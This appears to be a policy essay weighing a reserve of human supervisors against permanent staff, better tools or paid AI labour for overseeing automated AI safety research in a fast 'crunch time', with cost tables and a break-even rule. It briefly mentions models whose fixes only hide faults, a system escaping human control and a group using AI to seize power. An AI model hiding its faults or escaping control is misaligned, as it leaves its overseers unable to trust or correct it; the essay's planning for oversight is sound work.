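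Other problems can't wait. Some will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. For instance, a small group might use AI to seize power before superintelligence exists. If it succeeded, it would then control the superintelligence that others had hoped would help. Some opportunities will also close early. Countries are setting rules on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years.

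Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources from superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so both could promise now to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise.

People who join in crunch time will be too late to help with much of this. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also list preparations that take years, including training people.

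### Are trusted people slow to produce?

If people are still in charge during crunch time, they will make very important decisions based largely on what they already know, because they may not be able to learn fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, which is too little time for an adviser to teach him much about nuclear weapons.

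The best reply to the case against a reserve is that trusted, trained people may take as long to produce as a stockpile of vaccines. Better AI might make a good tutor, but it can't give somebody ten years of experience in a month, or a record of sound judgement that colleagues have seen for themselves.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mostly on people who will hold power, so their argument supports training executives, board members and officials more than it supports training reservists. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, so many of the people who will make decisions in crunch time may already have their jobs. An organisation could start teaching them now and, unlike with reservists, wouldn't have to call them up.

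Security vetting is also slow. ClearanceJobs, a US site for people with security clearances, reports that Top Secret cases take 243 days on average, including 97 for the background investigation and 126 for the decision that follows. That would leave a reservist four months of a twelve-month crunch time. Investigations have recently become faster, and by early 2026 the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations took 57 days on average, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. But that figure excludes the slowest cases and the decision stage, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that average times for first Top Secret clearances rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

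A government could shorten these delays. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends more staff for investigations, wider use of interim clearances, and requiring agencies to accept each other's vetting. These reforms wouldn't shorten the time it takes to become a good security researcher. Slow vetting is therefore a good reason to start vetting existing experts early, but a weak reason to train hundreds of new ones.

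Also, a mask protects its wearer however good AI becomes, but a checker's training is useful only until people can trust AI to do the checking. A three-year programme that starts in 2027 might finish just as that happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, since it will probably come late, but would still like at least some people to become experts in it. A similar approach might suit the training of checkers.

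### Paying for AI instead of salaries

Cotra's expectation that funders will move most of their money from salaries to AI labour follows from the same comparison. Funders would buy access to models or rent chips for roughly the same mix of research and policy work they now pay people to do.

A $300,000 salary would keep eight or nine agents running day and night for a year at $4 an hour, their cost in the study by Chen and colleagues. On some problems, they would be well worth the money. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23%. Both had between five and seven days. On questions without a good measure of success, the agents might produce only unconvincing papers.

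Cotra suggests that funders repeatedly test whether AI can do their grantees' work, and move money towards whatever it does well, to avoid a sudden switch in crunch time. If AI proved very good at mathematics, for example, a funder could support more mathematical kinds of safety research. She also suggests tracking spending on AI labour separately, so that a foundation expecting crunch time in six years could see whether that share of its spending was growing fast enough.

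A funder that sets aside money for AI labour still has it if crunch time never comes, whereas the money spent on a reserve's salaries and training is gone. But money is less useful if the funder can't get access to good models, or if its leaders can't decide to spend it.

Some kinds of people would still be worth hiring even as spending moves away from salaries. A foundation that paid for a thousand agents would still need somebody to choose their projects and notice when the results were wrong. It might employ a tenth as many people and be willing to pay each of them much more.

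### Permanent staff or better tools

To compare a reserve with its alternatives, suppose an organisation vets a corps of 50 people and trains them for two weeks a year. If each member costs $40,000 a year for pay, exercises and administration, the corps costs $6 million over three years. When crunch time comes, 30 members turn up. After allowing for the help they need, each does half as much directing and checking as an experienced member of staff, so the corps adds the equivalent of 15 experienced people.

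The organisation could instead hire permanent staff now. The Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, and earlier proposed a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per employee, including equipment and all other costs. At that rate, the corps's $2 million a year would pay for four or five people.

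In an emergency, the corps would supply the work of more than three times as many experienced people as the permanent staff would. But the permanent staff would have done 13 person-years of work in the three years before it, including some of the slow research that Byrnes thinks people can't do in a hurry. They would also know the systems and each other. Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, the centre could place some of its staff inside AI companies in ordinary times, where they would learn things a reservist could hardly learn in a two-week exercise.

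Better tools could achieve the same increase in checking without more people. If the organisation has 50 safety staff who can each supervise 50 researcher-equivalents, they can supervise 2,500 in total. The corps raises that to 3,250. A tool that let each of the 50 staff supervise 65 instead would have the same effect. With both, the organisation could supervise 4,225, because the reservists would use the tool too.

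MacAskill and Moorhouse support building useful AI tools early because even a few months' head start could matter enormously when events are moving fast. Researchers could collect good data on a problem now, define its questions clearly, and build software that lets a model work on it as soon as it is capable enough. For the logging problem, they might assemble hundreds of past cases in which a fix had only hidden a fault, with expert explanations of how to tell. Both an AI checker and a reservist could train on these cases.

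A new model may make such a tool obsolete within months, but the tool could still be worth building if those months were critical. People disagree about how much effort to put into such tools. One proposal in 2025 was that about 30% of people working on threats to humanity's future should focus on speeding up helpful AI applications. A reader who liked the idea thought the share should be closer to 5%.

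Sometimes a useful tool already exists, but the people who need it can't use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials working on sensitive subjects in the United States and Britain can't easily use the best publicly available models. Cotra worries about regulators with "horses and buggies" trying to keep up with companies that have fast cars. Changing procurement rules could help thousands of existing officials, probably for less than a large reserve would cost.

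### One hundred researchers out of 100,000

Neither better tools nor more people would help much if a company barely used its AI for safety. In the failure that Cotra thinks most likely, a company puts only 100 of its 100,000 researcher-equivalents (0.1%) on safety. Raising that share to 1% would add 900 researcher-equivalents.

With a span of 50, two people could supervise the original 100, and 20 could supervise 1,000. The table shows how many people the company would need at higher shares, and how many more that is than a safety staff of 50.

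| Share of AI labour on safety | Researcher-equivalents | People needed to supervise them | People missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| 2.5% | 2,500 | 50 | 0 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 950 |

Below a 2.5% share, extra supervisors would have nothing to supervise. Reservists could do research themselves, but 30 of them would add at most about 30 researcher-equivalents, while raising the share to 1% would add 900. Even if all 30 reservists were certain to come, a campaign to raise the share would add as much in expectation with only about a 3% chance of success.

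Safety's real share may be much higher than in Cotra's illustration. In Anthropic's sample week, safety received 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. If a company with 100,000 researcher-equivalents gave safety the same share of them, it would need 240 people to supervise the safety work, and a reserve could be very useful. But the 12% figure depends on what Anthropic counted as safety, and a company under pressure from competitors might cut the share just when AI became most useful for research.

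A binding commitment could prevent that. Cotra notes that companies say they will use AI for safety but not how much. She doubts that a large corporation would suddenly redirect a big part of its work, so she would like the share going to safety to rise gradually on a schedule. If it doubled every six months, it would go from 0.1% to 1% in about 20 months and reach 10% in another 20. The company could train more supervisors as the work grew, and outsiders would find out early if it was falling behind. She would also like companies to report the shares of human labour and model training that go to safety, provided the reporting didn't reward misleading figures.

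Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In 2023, sixteen companies made safety commitments to the White House, which set up no system for checking whether they kept them. Researchers later scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54% overall and 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%. A company may have done more than it disclosed, so the true record could be better.

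Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a more recent assessment of nine companies. The companies did worst on existential safety, which includes preventing a very capable system from escaping human control. The panel included several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Four companies didn't answer the survey that supplemented public information.

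The Institute for Progress suggests that companies and the government agree on a plan in advance. If automated AI research passed a certain level of risk, they would consider moving computing power and researchers to safety, to defences against misuse, or to making existing AI more widely useful. The institute doesn't propose making the plan binding, and thinks the main benefit would come from working it out. Doing so would at least show a company how many people it would need to supervise the extra work, and whether its own staff could do it.

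### A break-even rule

Whether a reserve is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to help and on what else the organisation could do with the same resources:

p × G > B

Here p is the probability that someone calls up the reserve in time and that people are then the bottleneck. G is the gain if both happen, and B is the expected gain from the best alternative use of the same preparation effort. We can measure both gains in expert-years. One expert-year is the directing and checking that an experienced person does in a year of crunch time.

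Preparing a reserve would also take up senior people's attention. Somebody must choose the reservists, write their exercises and judge their ability, and only a few people may be able to do this well. Cotra's own experience shows how hard it can be to save time by adding staff. When she ran a programme that made $25 million of grants for tests of AI agents, several people worked on it part-time, and she thought she might have got through the grants faster alone. She had found it hard to hire because her plan was still vague, and hard to accept work that wasn't done her way. The leaders of a new reserve might have both problems.

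Suppose crunch time comes in three years and lasts twelve months. There is a 50% chance that someone calls up the reserve in time, and a 40% chance that people are then the bottleneck, so p is 20%. If people are the bottleneck, the company is short 50 people, as in the table's 5% row. A week of a senior person's time is worth $40,000, or about $2 million a year, because the company can't easily find another.

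The reserve that takes the least effort to prepare is a register of 200 names. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends that government agencies keep a similar list of the AI security experts they already employ, with their skills and clearances. The register in this example also includes outsiders. It needs a part-time coordinator and five weeks of senior time over three years. In crunch time, 20 of the 200 people turn up, spend half the year on vetting and learning the systems, and then do half as much as an experienced person, which adds up to five expert-years.

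The trained corps of 50 supplies 15 expert-years, as before, and takes a week of senior staff time per member. A reserve of 500 requires ten times the resources. It could supply 150 expert-years, but the company can use only 50 of them.

Suppose the company instead spends $8 million on better tools, with a 50% chance of raising the existing staff's span by 20%. That increase would be worth ten more people. Tools also help only if people are the bottleneck, which has a 40% chance, so the expected gain is 10 × 50% × 40%, or two expert-years. The gain is proportional to spending, up to the 50 people the company is missing.

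| | Register of 200 names | Corps of 50 | Reserve of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money over three years | $0.3 million | $6 million | $60 million |
| Senior people's time | 5 weeks | 50 weeks | 500 weeks |
| Total cost | $0.5 million | $8 million | $80 million |
| Gain if needed, in expert-years (G) | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Expected gain (p × G) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Expected gain from tools at the same cost (B) | 0.1 | 2 | 10, with $40 million left over |

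On these assumptions, the register is excellent value and the corps is reasonable value. The reserve of 500 is poor value, because tools would fill the same gap for half the cost. The reserve would also take up more than three senior people full-time for three years. A reserve of about 170 would fill the gap for around $27 million.

All of these figures are guesses, and the corps' lead over tools is too small to be reliable. The register's lead is much more reliable, because even if only three of the 200 people turned up, it would still beat tools with the same resources.

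### What would change the ranking

The size of the shortage matters most for the reserve of 500. If the company gave 10% of its AI labour to safety instead of 5%, it would be short 150 people, and the reserve could fill the whole gap. The reserve's expected gain would rise to 30 expert-years, and tools would have to cost $120 million to match it. The large reserve does better than tools once safety's share of AI labour passes 7.5%. But at 1%, neither would help, because 20 people could already supervise all the safety work.

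Changing the supervision span has a similar effect. With a span of 25, the company would need 200 people even at the 5% share, so the large reserve would again be worthwhile. With a span of 150, it would need only 34, fewer than it already has. An organisation should therefore try to measure the span before deciding to recruit hundreds of people.

The corps is more sensitive to the value of senior attention. It stops being better than tools if a week of senior time is worth more than $120,000, assuming engineers can build the tools without much senior help. A week of the right person's time could be worth far more than that if only five people understand how the company's models hide their faults. The register is still a good use of effort even at $700,000 a week because it needs so little senior time.

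The corps needs at least a one-in-three chance of being called up to be a better use of effort than tools, while the register needs about one in sixteen. Doubling the chance of a call-up does as much good as doubling the number of useful reservists, and an organisation could raise that chance with little effort by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers, though that could be hard to measure.

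The 40% chance that people are the bottleneck matters a great deal to a funder choosing between a corps and AI labour, though it doesn't affect the comparison with tools, which also help only when people are the bottleneck. If people are the bottleneck, the corps's 15 expert-years make 750 researcher-equivalents usable for a year, so its expected gain is 150. The same $8 million would run about 230 agents for a year at $4 an hour. If each agent is worth one researcher and they help only when people aren't the bottleneck, their expected gain is about 140, almost the same as the corps's. If the chance that people are the bottleneck is 20%, the corps's gain falls to 75 and the agents' rises to about 180. But if the price of AI labour rises tenfold, the agents are worth very little at either probability.

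Permanent staff are harder to compare with the corps because they do much of their work before crunch time. The corps's budget would pay for four or five of them, and they wouldn't need to be called up. Their expected contribution in crunch time is about 1.8 expert-years, compared with the corps's three, but they also do 13 years of ordinary work beforehand. The corps is therefore better only if a year of directing and checking in crunch time is worth about ten times as much as a year of ordinary work. That is easy to accept under the bottleneck model, in which each checker makes 50 researcher-equivalents usable. A reader who agrees with Stein-Perlman that crunch time is more valuable, but by an unclear margin, probably wouldn't accept it and should hire permanent staff now.

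Crunch time may also never come, or may not take the form that planners expect. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, disagreed about how likely AI research is to become highly automated. Some saw AI as just another software tool for researchers. If the chance of crunch time is 50%, options that help only in crunch time have half the expected gain they would have if it were certain, while the permanent staff's ordinary work keeps its full value.

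For this reason, the Institute for Progress prefers measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. A register easily meets this standard. A corps could meet it if its members also helped respond to ordinary cyberattacks, but not if it consisted of 500 people trained only to supervise automated safety research. The institute also wants to avoid putting more careful companies at a disadvantage, which could happen if a reserve recruited mainly from large safety teams. The companies that had invested most in safety would then lose the most staff when the government called up the reserve.

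*Radical Optionality* suggests a much looser standard for governments. It argues that if they accept that transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, virtually anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. That argument is persuasive about money, since the reserve of 500 would cost less over three years than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would spend in one under the Institute for Progress's proposal, and a government could afford both. But it couldn't as easily find the 500 weeks of senior time, because the people able to train the reservists would mostly be the same people who build the tests, advise officials and investigate incidents.
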